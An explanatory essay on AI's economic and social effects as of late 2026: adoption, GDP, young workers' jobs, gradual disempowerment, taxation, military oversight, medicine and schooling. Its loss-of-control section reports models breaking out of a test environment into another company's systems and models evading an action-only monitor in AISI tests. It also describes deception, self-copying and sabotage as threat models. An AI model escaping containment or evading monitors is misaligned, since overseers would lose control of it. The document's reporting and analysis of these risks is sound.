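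Electric motors took about 17 years from the first power stations to reach a similar share of factory power, so AI has had a very fast start. The two shares aren't quite comparable, though, because a machine with an electric motor no longer used steam, while someone who asks a chatbot for a first draft may do the rest of the job as before.

The survey also predates the agents of 2026, which can work for hours unsupervised. Time spent using AI is a poor measure of what these agents do, because a programmer whose agent finishes a day's work overnight might report ten minutes of use.

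Evidence from firms is more recent and points to shallow use. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a review by Federal Reserve economists mostly completed in June, finds that adoption is growing rapidly but that most firms either don't use AI or don't use it very intensively. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed executives at typical American firms, also finds adoption "widespread but shallow". The executives reported higher productivity, but the measured gains were smaller than they perceived. Most of the gains seemed to come from new products and more demand rather than from cutting costs, which may be one reason AI has led to few layoffs.

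OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). That is enormous for a company that launched its main product four years ago, but it is only about 0.15% of American GDP, and some of it comes from abroad. Customers may get far more value from AI than they pay for it, but the revenue does not yet suggest that AI does a large part of the economy's work.

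### What the boom has done to GDP

So far AI has affected the economy mostly through the construction of data centres. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projects that American investment in AI data centres will average about 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032. The railway and electrification booms were smaller relative to the economy of their time.

AI investment has raised American GDP by much less than the amount spent. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to compare the economy with and without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. But he assumes that 75% of the extra spending went on imports, mainly computers, which add nothing to American GDP. The buildout alone had therefore raised GDP by only about 0.3%.

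The accompanying rise in share prices made people richer, and they spent more. With this effect included, the total is about 0.6% of GDP, and unemployment is about 0.3 percentage points lower. Some of the extra demand displaced other activity, because the economy was already near full employment and interest rates rose in response. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Furman stresses that these estimates come from a single model. He calculates that if the boom and the share gains both disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year.

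These figures leave out anything AI does to make work more productive, which is what matters in the long run. Furman thinks he can see signs of such gains "if you squint", but calls them debatable and not large. American productivity growth has risen from around 1.5% to 2.2% a year, according to EIG, a think tank. The timing suggests that something other than AI started the rise, because it began when AI investment was still small and during a post-pandemic burst of job changes and new businesses. Carollo and colleagues also trace it to causes that came before generative AI. AI could be contributing by now, and that becomes more likely the longer growth stays at the higher rate.

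### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence that AI has already affected employment concerns people at the start of their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They rank occupations by how much of the work a language model could affect and divide them into five groups.

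Total employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by 4% even in the group most exposed to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

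The 19% shortfall hardly shows in the totals because it applies to few people. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample, and about 57% of them were in the exposed groups, so the shortfall comes to about 1% of all jobs in the sample.

Firms achieved this mostly by hiring fewer young people. After 2022 young workers became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and the drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in barely exposed ones. AI-exposed graduates in California may be an exception. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite work by Hyman and others that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among them. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) now follows job losses in the state through claims for unemployment benefit.

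The evidence that points most directly to AI comes from Anthropic's data on how people use Claude. Young people's employment fell in occupations where people mostly had Claude do tasks for them, but was flat or rising in occupations where they mostly worked through tasks with it. A general slump in office hiring would not obviously produce that pattern.

### Interest rates, education and the pandemic

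AI-exposed jobs differ from other jobs in many ways, any of which could explain the gap. The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, and higher rates discourage hiring. People in exposed jobs are also more likely to have degrees and to be able to work from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for each of these, using a second sample of firms that goes back to 2018. They compare young people's employment in the most and least exposed groups of occupations. The ranges below follow from their published standard errors.

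| What the comparison adjusts for | Gap for ages 22–25 | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9% | −25% to −11% |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8% | −26% to −10% |
| Working from home | −15.2% | −24% to −6% |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1% | −19% to +1% |
| All three | −8.0% | −19% to +3% |

Interest rates make almost no difference. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argued in an earlier reply to critics, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), that rates poorly explain why hiring fell so much more for beginners. But the measure of sensitivity to interest rates comes from data before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected office work.

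Education is more of a problem, because adjusting for it halves the gap. Graduates' jobs may have suffered for a reason unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, in which case the smaller figure is closer to AI's effect. Or language models may be best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. The payroll data don't show which explanation is right, and the true effect could lie between the two figures or outside that range.

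The timing is another reason to doubt that AI caused the decline. Exposed jobs did unusually well early in the pandemic and began losing ground in mid-2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. Of the 30-point relative fall since then, about 13 points only reversed the earlier gains. The other 17 came after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but firms could hardly have replaced many beginners with the error-prone chatbots of early 2023. AI is a more plausible explanation for the gap's continued widening in 2025 and 2026 than for the first part of the decline.

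The gap also looks smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13.2% in the payroll sample but 2.2% in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, with an uncertainty range that includes zero. The payroll sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. In a summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that the difference between the two datasets is concentrated in education, health care and public administration, and that part of it reflects changes to the survey's weights. Applying the 19% to the whole country would be unwise.

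### Why other studies find less

The Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale, tracks the mix of occupations across the whole workforce. If clerks fell from 10% of workers to 8% while nurses rose from 10% to 12%, the mix would have shifted by two percentage points. Early in 2026, the lab said the data "largely reflects stability", according to Fortune (2026). In its 14 October analysis, the lab still found no clear sign that AI was affecting employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

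This is consistent with the payroll study. A shortfall of about 1% of jobs would shift the national mix of jobs by at most one percentage point, and ordinary changes in the economy could easily hide that. The lab's measure is good at ruling out a large upheaval, but it can easily miss a small change among beginners.

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) studied the group most likely to suffer. They used the government's monthly household survey to compare recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026 with earlier summers. The unemployment rate did not spike, and it did not rise significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. The rate is almost two percentage points higher when it includes graduates who wanted a job but had stopped looking, but this broader measure did not rise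 significantly either.

Unemployment figures, however, do not count a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a shop. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, compares graduates by subject. For those with the most AI-exposed degrees, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying industries. If a fifth of graduates had such degrees, a 5-point fall in their employment would lower the rate for all graduates by only one point, which a household survey could easily miss.

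The largest estimate, 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs, comes from *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group that former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. It is the difference between actual white-collar employment, about 31.9 million, and the 33.4 million there would be if the 2005–2019 trend had continued (Irwin and Brown, *1m+ missing jobs*, 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

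The report's conclusion that these people "aren't being laid off" but were never hired matches the payroll study. But the 1.5 million is a poor estimate of AI's effect, because it includes everything that has moved white-collar employment away from its earlier trend. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree. Their figures on job advertisements are more specific to AI. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of advertisements was 3% to 8% below its average for 2021–2026, while in the broader economy it hardly changed.

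Goldman Sachs counts only the layoffs that companies blamed on AI, which is a much narrower measure. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) gives the total as 208,000 from May 2023 to October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while American employers lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month. Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, because it sounds better than falling sales, or they may avoid mentioning AI for fear of bad publicity. The count also leaves out jobs that firms decided not to fill. Goldman estimates that building data centres has raised construction employment to 319,000 above trend, so this work may so far have created more jobs than companies say AI has cut.

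The November jobs report fits this picture of little hiring and little firing. Unemployment was 4.0% and the number of jobs fell by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026). That drop is well within the survey's margin of error. In such a labour market, people with jobs are likely to keep them but first jobs are hard to find, whether or not AI is the cause.

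### What would count as a break

A July 2026 note from the Federal Reserve proposes watching whether AI's effects stay concentrated in investment or spread to the labour market and productivity. Financial markets have reacted strongly to AI news, but output and employment figures show few signs of a broad transformation. A large investment boom alone would not be new, since railways and electricity also had them.

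Trouble for beginners in a few occupations would not be new either. Earlier technologies closed off some careers, and young people went into others. It would be more significant if the gap spread to workers in their forties, especially if firms began dismissing them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that experienced workers are protected by knowledge they picked up on the job, which is harder for AI to reproduce. If that protection failed, AI would be replacing much more than textbook knowledge.

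Electric motors took about 20 years to go from 5% to 50% of factory power. If AI did a quarter of all office work by 2028, without people redoing it, it would clearly be spreading faster than that. This would also be strong evidence against the view that AI will take decades to change the economy. Researchers would have to survey what share of finished work came from AI, because hours of use would no longer indicate it.

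The most important difference would be what happens to people whose old work disappears. Past technologies left them plenty of other work that machines couldn't do. In the payroll sample, young people's employment in less exposed occupations has grown almost enough to offset the losses in more exposed ones, so their total employment is about 2% lower than in November 2022. A break from this pattern would show up as several years in which output kept growing while employment fell in exposed occupations and stopped growing in the others.

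## Government, state power and human control

People have some influence over governments and employers even where they can't vote. Governments tax their wages and need them as soldiers, clerks and teachers, and companies need staff, who can leave. If AI could do all of that work, people would lose much of this influence along with their wages, even if the AI worked as intended.

### Gradual disempowerment

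Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, contrast this slow loss of influence with the abrupt AI takeover that people who write about AI safety more often discuss. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures mostly serve human interests today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate choices, such as how to vote and what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
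3. As AI replaces human work, the influence that comes from being needed disappears, and votes and purchases count for less.
4. Institutions already reward some behaviour that harms people, and AI would pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. A loss of influence in one area spreads to others. A company can turn wealth into political influence, for example, and then into laws that make it wealthier.
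6. If this continues, people end up unable to direct resources or events, and perhaps unable to secure their own survival.

The need for human cooperation has always limited what rulers can do. In August 1991, a coup by Soviet hardliners collapsed within days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. A government with automated forces would not face such a refusal. Kulveit and colleagues also expect politicians to rely more and more on AI to draft laws, and even to tell them what the existing law is.

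People without jobs could still vote, which might protect their interests. Pensioners do little paid work, yet democratic governments spend heavily on them. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and an election only matters if officials and soldiers make the loser leave office. People would therefore be more likely to lose the leverage of their labour than the influence of their votes.

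*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes by a sympathetic critic, disputes the last step of the argument. If wages vanish, income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. Presidents and the heads of AI companies would still have money, formal authority and AI advisers. Truthful advisers would warn these leaders that they were about to lose control, and a few dozen people should be able to agree on how to prevent it. The critic therefore expects power to become extremely concentrated but remain with people. For everyone to lose power, the AI systems would probably have to be misaligned, pursuing aims that people did not intend.

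That seems right about who would be in charge, but a citizen with no wages, savings or influence over the government is in a similar position whether a small elite or machines run the country. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) examines such an outcome, in which AGI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. He calls it a tail risk, meaning it is unlikely but would be very serious.

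Another objection, from Jedlička (2026) in *Why do we need social singularity?*, is that these scenarios include only feedback loops that make things worse, as if nobody would notice and organise against them. He thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could be enough to cause an abrupt social break, much as a rumour can cause a run on a sound bank. If so, the largest disruption might come before AGI exists.

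Resistance is likely, but it would become less effective as AI took over people's work. Strikes hurt employers who need workers, and tax revolts hurt governments that depend on workers' taxes. People would therefore have the most leverage early on, when the danger would be hardest to see.

### The intelligence curse and the oil states

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine reach a similar conclusion in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) by looking at incentives. They argue that powerful institutions look after people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten an institution's hold on power. A state builds schools partly because educated citizens earn more and pay more tax. If its revenue came from AI companies instead, better schools would bring it no extra money.

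Drago and Laine draw a comparison with rentier states, which live mainly on income from a resource such as oil. Many of these states have served their citizens badly, a pattern economists call the resource curse. They expect the AI version to be worse because oil runs out and people have to extract it, whereas AI could keep improving and run its own industry.

Oil states vary widely. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, have had long-serving autocrats, and earned a little over $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea was still 109 in 2010. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share the money when they fear a revolt.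 Drago and Laine reply that surveillance and autonomous weapons could remove that fear.

Norway is the most hopeful case. Its oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each citizen. Norway was a stable democracy with a competent civil service before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite research finding that states that were already fairly democratic avoided the political damage oil did elsewhere. This suggests that established democracies have a better chance of avoiding such damage than the average oil state.

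But Norway gets only about 30% of its state revenue from oil. It still needs its people to pay taxes and to do nearly all the work. No oil state has ever been able to do without its citizens, so Norway's success doesn't show how a democracy would treat people it didn't need.

A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* on LessWrong objects that Norway and the Congo, another of the essay's examples, differ in too many ways for the contrast to prove anything about institutions. Oman and Equatorial Guinea make a better pair, though two countries are still a very small sample. Competition also weakens the comparison between AI and oil. An oilfield keeps its value without effort from its owner, but an AI company has to stay ahead of rivals trying to build something better or cheaper. If competition drives prices down to cost, there may be no large AI profits for a rentier state to depend on.

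Drago and Laine offer a way to check their prediction. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022. If that share rose towards the 30% that Norway gets from oil, or the 75% that Saudi Arabia gets, they would take it as a sign that the curse was taking hold. The share was 11.9% in 2023, according to the OECD's *Revenue Statistics 2025*.

### Taxes when wages shrink

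Most governments do rely largely on taxing wages. In the same OECD figures, social security contributions made up 25.5% of tax revenue and personal income tax another 23.7%. Most income tax came from wages and salaries in all 29 countries with a breakdown. Labour income is also the main source of funding for pensions, health care and other social protection in most countries, according to the OECD's *Financing of Social Protection* (2026).

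The United States depends on wages even more for its revenue. In *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Price and Suresh (2026) estimate that 84% of federal revenue comes from individual and payroll taxes. In a later RAND brief, *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, Wenger (2026) attributes about two-thirds to taxes on labour. The lower figure is probably the better measure of dependence on wages, because individuals also pay income tax on dividends and other investment income.

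Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country taxes wages at 30% and income from capital at 15%, and that AI cuts workers' share of all income from 60% to 20%.

| | Before AI | After AI, no growth | After AI, economy 50% larger | Same, with capital taxed at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Income from capital | 40 | 80 | 120 | 120 |
| Tax on wages | 18 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Tax on capital | 6 | 12 | 18 | 36 |
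| Total revenue | 24 | 18 | 27 | 45 |

Without growth, revenue falls by a quarter. If the economy grows by half, revenue rises from 24 to 27. But workers' pay after tax has dropped from 42 to 21, so the government has an extra 3 to replace a loss of 21.

If the government doubled the tax on capital, it could pay for everything it did before and replace all the lost pay. The owners of capital would still keep 84 after tax, compared with 34 before AI. The example ignores the risk that investors would invest less or move their money abroad. Even so, a country that had grown this much could afford to support its people. Kulveit, Drago and their co-authors question whether its government would still have a reason to do so.

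Price and Suresh reach a similar figure for the United States. If a few companies own the AI and charge monopoly prices, lost wages turn into profits, and corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the rates on labour. If AI is available at close to cost, there is much less profit to tax. Prices might also fall, which would shrink tax receipts in dollars but not the government's debts.

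Forecasts for the next few years are milder. Iselin and Nunn of the Yale Budget Lab project that rapid AI growth could add up to $216 billion, or 3.3%, to federal revenue in 2030 (TaxProf Blog, *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System*, 2026). The gain is limited partly because income shifts towards capital, which the United States taxes more lightly than labour. The forecast deficit for that year is $2.2 trillion, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026). Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner's *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) studies scenarios that include job losses and a rising capital share. AI improves the budget outlook in all of them, but debt keeps rising, according to the Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*. These studies are of little use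 for judging Price and Suresh's extreme case, in which AI replaces all human labour.

*AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor’s Share of Income* (2026), from the American technology think tank ITIF, argues that the tax base is safe. By its calculation, the labour share would have to fall from 57% to about 21% within ten years for revenue to be below its starting level. But that level is a fixed number of dollars, and the growth rate used appears to include inflation. A government with the same number of dollars ten years later would be much poorer, because pensions, salaries and prices would have risen. ITIF also expects displaced workers to find new jobs. That is reasonable for today's AI, but AGI might be able to do the new jobs too.

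Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, suggest that governments change what they tax in two stages. While people still do most of the consuming, governments could tax consumption, whether people pay for it from wages or wealth. Later, AI systems might absorb most resources, for instance by building ever more data centres. Little of that would become human consumption, so governments would have to tax the AI capital directly.

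They treat this second stage like harvesting a forest, where taking more now gives people more to consume but leaves less to grow. In their simple model, the best annual tax on AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at around 4%. They warn that taxing computing power too early would discourage useful investment. In the meantime, they favour public investment funds, which would give citizens a share of the gains before wages disappeared.

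### Who gives AI its power

All these scenarios assume that people hand a great deal of control to AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor think is avoidable. AI Snake Oil defines capability as the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, and power as the ability to change the environment. Amodei's description of "powerful AI" mixes the two. It includes proving unsolved theorems, which takes capability, and ordering materials and directing experiments, which also takes accounts, money and permission that people can refuse to give. Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to have strong reasons to keep AI supervised, and want regulation to reinforce those reasons.

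The strength of those reasons depends on how good the AI is. Suppose the imaginary insurer pays $5 to have an employee check each of the AI's decisions, and the employee catches half the mistakes. In year 5 the AI gets 14% of claims wrong and each mistake costs $100, so the check saves $7 on average and is worth paying for. By year 7 the AI gets only 6% wrong, so the check saves $3 on average and the insurer drops it.

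Capability is different from power, but people are tempted to give more power to more capable AI systems. This may be sensible for routine claims. It is more dangerous when a rare mistake would mostly hurt people outside the firm, because the firm has little reason to consider that harm.

Competition adds to the temptation. Kulveit and colleagues argue that organisations which keep people in charge will lose ground to faster and cheaper ones that don't. A regulator can ease this pressure within one country by requiring every insurer to keep a human check. Nobody can impose such a rule on rival armies, so they have to rely on agreements. After President Trump met President Xi in November 2026, the US Treasury secretary said the two had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks mentioned this agreement, according to Voice of America's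 *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026).

There is little public evidence on how much authority organisations give their AI agents. At Anthropic, people still supervised the 26% of research and development work that Claude led in August. Most other firms use AI too little for the question to arise. It has arisen in the American military, whose dispute with Anthropic shows that a customer can penalise a developer for trying to limit its AI's power. Anthropic asked for assurances that Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. An appeals court upheld the label in September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026).

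### Whether the first country to build AGI would dominate

The fear of falling behind is strongest between states. Some people argue that the first country to build AGI would gain an advantage decisive enough to dominate the others for the foreseeable future. They usually reason that AGI would speed up its owner's AI research, so a small lead would grow. Suppose the leader is six months ahead when its research starts to go ten times as fast. By the time its rival reaches the same point, the leader has made progress that would have taken five years at the old pace. It could use that lead for weapons, intelligence and cyberattacks before anyone caught up.

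Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the lead wouldn't last, because hundreds of thousands of people, most of them in private companies, understand the technology, and that is too many to keep it secret. They also deny that a few months would be critical. Drawing on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, they argue that countries gain most from a general-purpose technology by using it widely, whoever invented it. In 2025 they estimated that Chinese developers were at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones, but that China was much further behind in digitisation, cloud computing and workforce training.

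The importance of a six-month lead depends on how fast the leader is progressing. At the doubled pace that METR measured at Anthropic, six months brings as much progress as a year did before, which is too small a lead for world domination. If AI research became self-accelerating, a six-month lead could matter far more.

Knowledge also spreads more easily than chips. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, which is in Tennessee. Chinese laboratories have made up some of the difference by renting Nvidia chips abroad, but since 19 November an American rule has required licences for much of this renting. Citing unnamed sources, the Business Times reports in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*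 (November 2026) that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to those chips entirely.

So a Chinese laboratory might learn how to build AGI soon after an American one and still be unable to run much of it. The American advantage would then last longer than Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about secrets implies, and China would have a strong reason to make its own chips.

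The argument about wide use is persuasive for economic strength, which depends on millions of firms, but weaker for military uses. An intelligence agency with a much better hacking system could use it within days, without waiting for factories to reorganise or workers to retrain.

### Why harm may come before the benefits

The weak links that delay the benefits of AI may make its harms arrive sooner, as Jones warns. If AI made card payments instant and free, shoppers would save a few seconds and shops a small fee, but if criminals used AI to shut down the payment network for a week, many shops could sell almost nothing. To illustrate the difference with the weak-link formula, suppose a group of tasks earns 2% of all income and the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.3. An unlimited supply of those tasks would raise output by 0.9%, but cutting the supply to a tenth would halve output. With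 σ at 0.5, the gain would be 2% and the loss 15%.

These losses would last only until someone repaired the damage, and AI can help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do. But an attacker needs to succeed only once, with a system that is good at one thing, while the benefits of AGI require many abilities and years of adoption.

### Loss of control

METR describes loss of control as AI systems operating beyond human oversight. It can happen passively, when people stop supervising a system, or actively, when the system undermines their attempts to control it. Gradual disempowerment is mostly passive. In the active case, a misaligned system might deceive its overseers, copy itself elsewhere or sabotage their work. Misaligned systems that ran companies, armies or government departments would already have the resources to do serious damage.

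Neither kind of loss depends on a system meeting a definition of AGI or on anyone declaring that it has. A model could be good enough at hacking and deception to escape its operators but still be bad at other work, such as law. OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into another company's systems before anyone at OpenAI had said the AGI era had begun. Deliberate misuse doesn't require AGI either. METR cites tests of an OpenAI model from 2024 that few people would call AGI. Evaluators preferred its instructions relating to chemical and biological weapons to those of experts 72% of the time.

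Oversight is also getting harder. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. Reading that reasoning has been one of the main ways to check what models are doing. Testers also told models to escape from weak simulated test environments, with a monitor that could see only the models' actions. Recent models evaded the monitor more often than earlier ones had.

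The institute had told the models to try, so the result is evidence of ability but not of how often a model would try this unprompted. In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. If METR is right, more capable models will be more dangerous unless the safeguards improve too.

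## Daily life and the place of work in it

Most people would probably first notice very capable AI as nearly free expert advice. They can already ask a chatbot about a rash, a child's algebra or a tenancy agreement at any hour. Better AI would make the answers more reliable, but the patient may still need an operation, the child somewhere to spend the day and the tenant a cheaper flat. Hospitals, schools, housing and laws change much more slowly than AI does.

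### Medical care

On 7 January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a free service that advises people on how urgently they need to see a clinician. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* warns that the service's mistakes can reach patients without a clinician to catch them, and cites evidence that patients follow chatbots' medical advice whether or not it is good.

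The advice can be very good. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a Google system called AMIE on 100 patients who had booked urgent appointments at a Boston clinic. Each patient first described the problem to AMIE in a text chat while a doctor watched, and no doctor had to stop a chat for safety. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases. Evaluators who didn't know which lists came from AMIE rated its lists about as good as the clinicians', though the clinicians' treatment plans were more practical and cost-effective. But the clinicians received AMIE's list before they saw the patient, so the two sets of diagnoses weren't independent. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether AMIE made anyone healthier.

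A much larger trial in Kenya, with 9,691 patients, tested for an effect on health. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly gave about half of 103 clinical officers (practitioners with a three-year diploma) an AI that checked their notes as they typed. The AI cost four cents for each patient it helped with, and it clearly improved treatment plans, as judged by experts. Yet treatment failed within two weeks for 2.2% of patients with the AI and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the 95% range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The AI may therefore have a modest benefit, but a large one is unlikely.

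One reason may be that staff often ignored good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the AI had raised its most serious warning, and judged about 92% of the advice safe and appropriate. The clinical officers fully followed the advice in only a fifth of the cases. The model was GPT-4o, which is far behind today's best, but a better model's advice would still help only if the person treating the patient followed it. In Michigan Public (2026), one clinical officer says she would have missed a child's condition without the AI. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment, and the child may need surgery. This care costs more than the AI's warning, which was almost free.

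The law is another constraint. American law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, but Utah can waive its rules for AI companies, as ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) explains. In January the state agreed to let the company Doctronic use AI to renew existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports on the first five months, when doctors still checked every request. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. They thought it had been too cautious in almost a third of the cases it declined to renew. The results are encouraging, but the sample was small and the doctors worked for Doctronic.

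About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefits yet. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement late, and called for the pilot's suspension.

In October Utah went further and allowed an AI to write first prescriptions, though only for mild to moderate acne. Patients pay $4.99 a month and scan their faces with an app, which chooses from eight topical treatments. According to TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026), doctors will check the first 100 prescriptions before they go to the pharmacy and the next 400 afterwards. After that, a doctor will review at least 10% each month. If the trial goes well, patients could soon get other simple treatments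 this way, which would require permission but no new AI ability.

### A drug that AI found

New treatments will take longer to reach patients. Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung-scarring disease that typically kills within two to four years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine used AI to identify the protein the drug blocks and to design the molecule. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September 2026 that the first patient had received a dose in a Phase 3 trial, the large test that normally comes before approval.

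The company's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, says that AI has helped it get from nothing to a drug candidate in 9 to 18 months, but that afterwards "you're moving with the speed of traffic". Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, gives the planned dates, which imply the following timetable:

| Stage | Planned end | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Recruit 320 patients at about 50 sites | November 2028 | 26 months |
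| Treat the last patient for 52 weeks | November 2029 | 12 months |
| Report initial results | December 2029 | 1 month |
| Apply for approval | March 2030 | 3 months |
| Receive approval, if the drug works | September 2030 | 6 months |

Insilico identified the protein at the end of 2019, so patients would wait almost 11 years for the drug. An AI that could design the molecule instantly would have saved at most about 18 months. Recruiting trial patients faster would help more, since recruitment takes over half of the remaining time.

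AI could also make more drugs succeed. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. If better AI raised that to three in ten, the same hospitals and volunteers would produce three times as many new medicines, even if each took just as long.

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's Dario Amodei thought powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. He acknowledged that clinical trials are slow, but argued that this is partly because many drugs barely work, and researchers need a lot of data to detect a small effect. A drug with a dramatic effect could pass a smaller and faster trial. This is a good argument for cures, but it would still take years to learn whether a treatment for ageing was safe in the long run.

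Cowen doesn't believe AI will cure everything in a few years, and says even bioscientists who expect a great deal from AI disagree with the idea. He expects people to insist on human trials even when they trust an AI's simulation, so taking part in experiments could become a common job.

### Schooling

Any child with a phone can already have a patient AI tutor, but having one doesn't guarantee learning. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and some with neither. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but on a later exam without it, its users scored 17% lower than students who had practised without a chatbot. The version with hints raised practice scores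 by 127%, but it didn't improve exam scores or clearly lower them.

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone et al., 2025), a World Bank study in Nigeria, had a better result. It evaluated a six-week after-school programme in which teachers guided students as they used a chatbot. Test scores rose by 0.31 standard deviations, enough to lift a student from the middle of the class to about the 62nd percentile. The comparison group got no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the extra teaching. Both experiments used models that are now old. Newer models are better both at explaining things and at doing students' homework for them.

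Parents might notice cheap tutoring now but little change in the school day for years, because schools also look after children while parents work, let them spend time with other children, and award qualifications that employers trust. Even if a machine taught every lesson, children would still need somewhere to go, and most countries require them to attend school or have an approved alternative.

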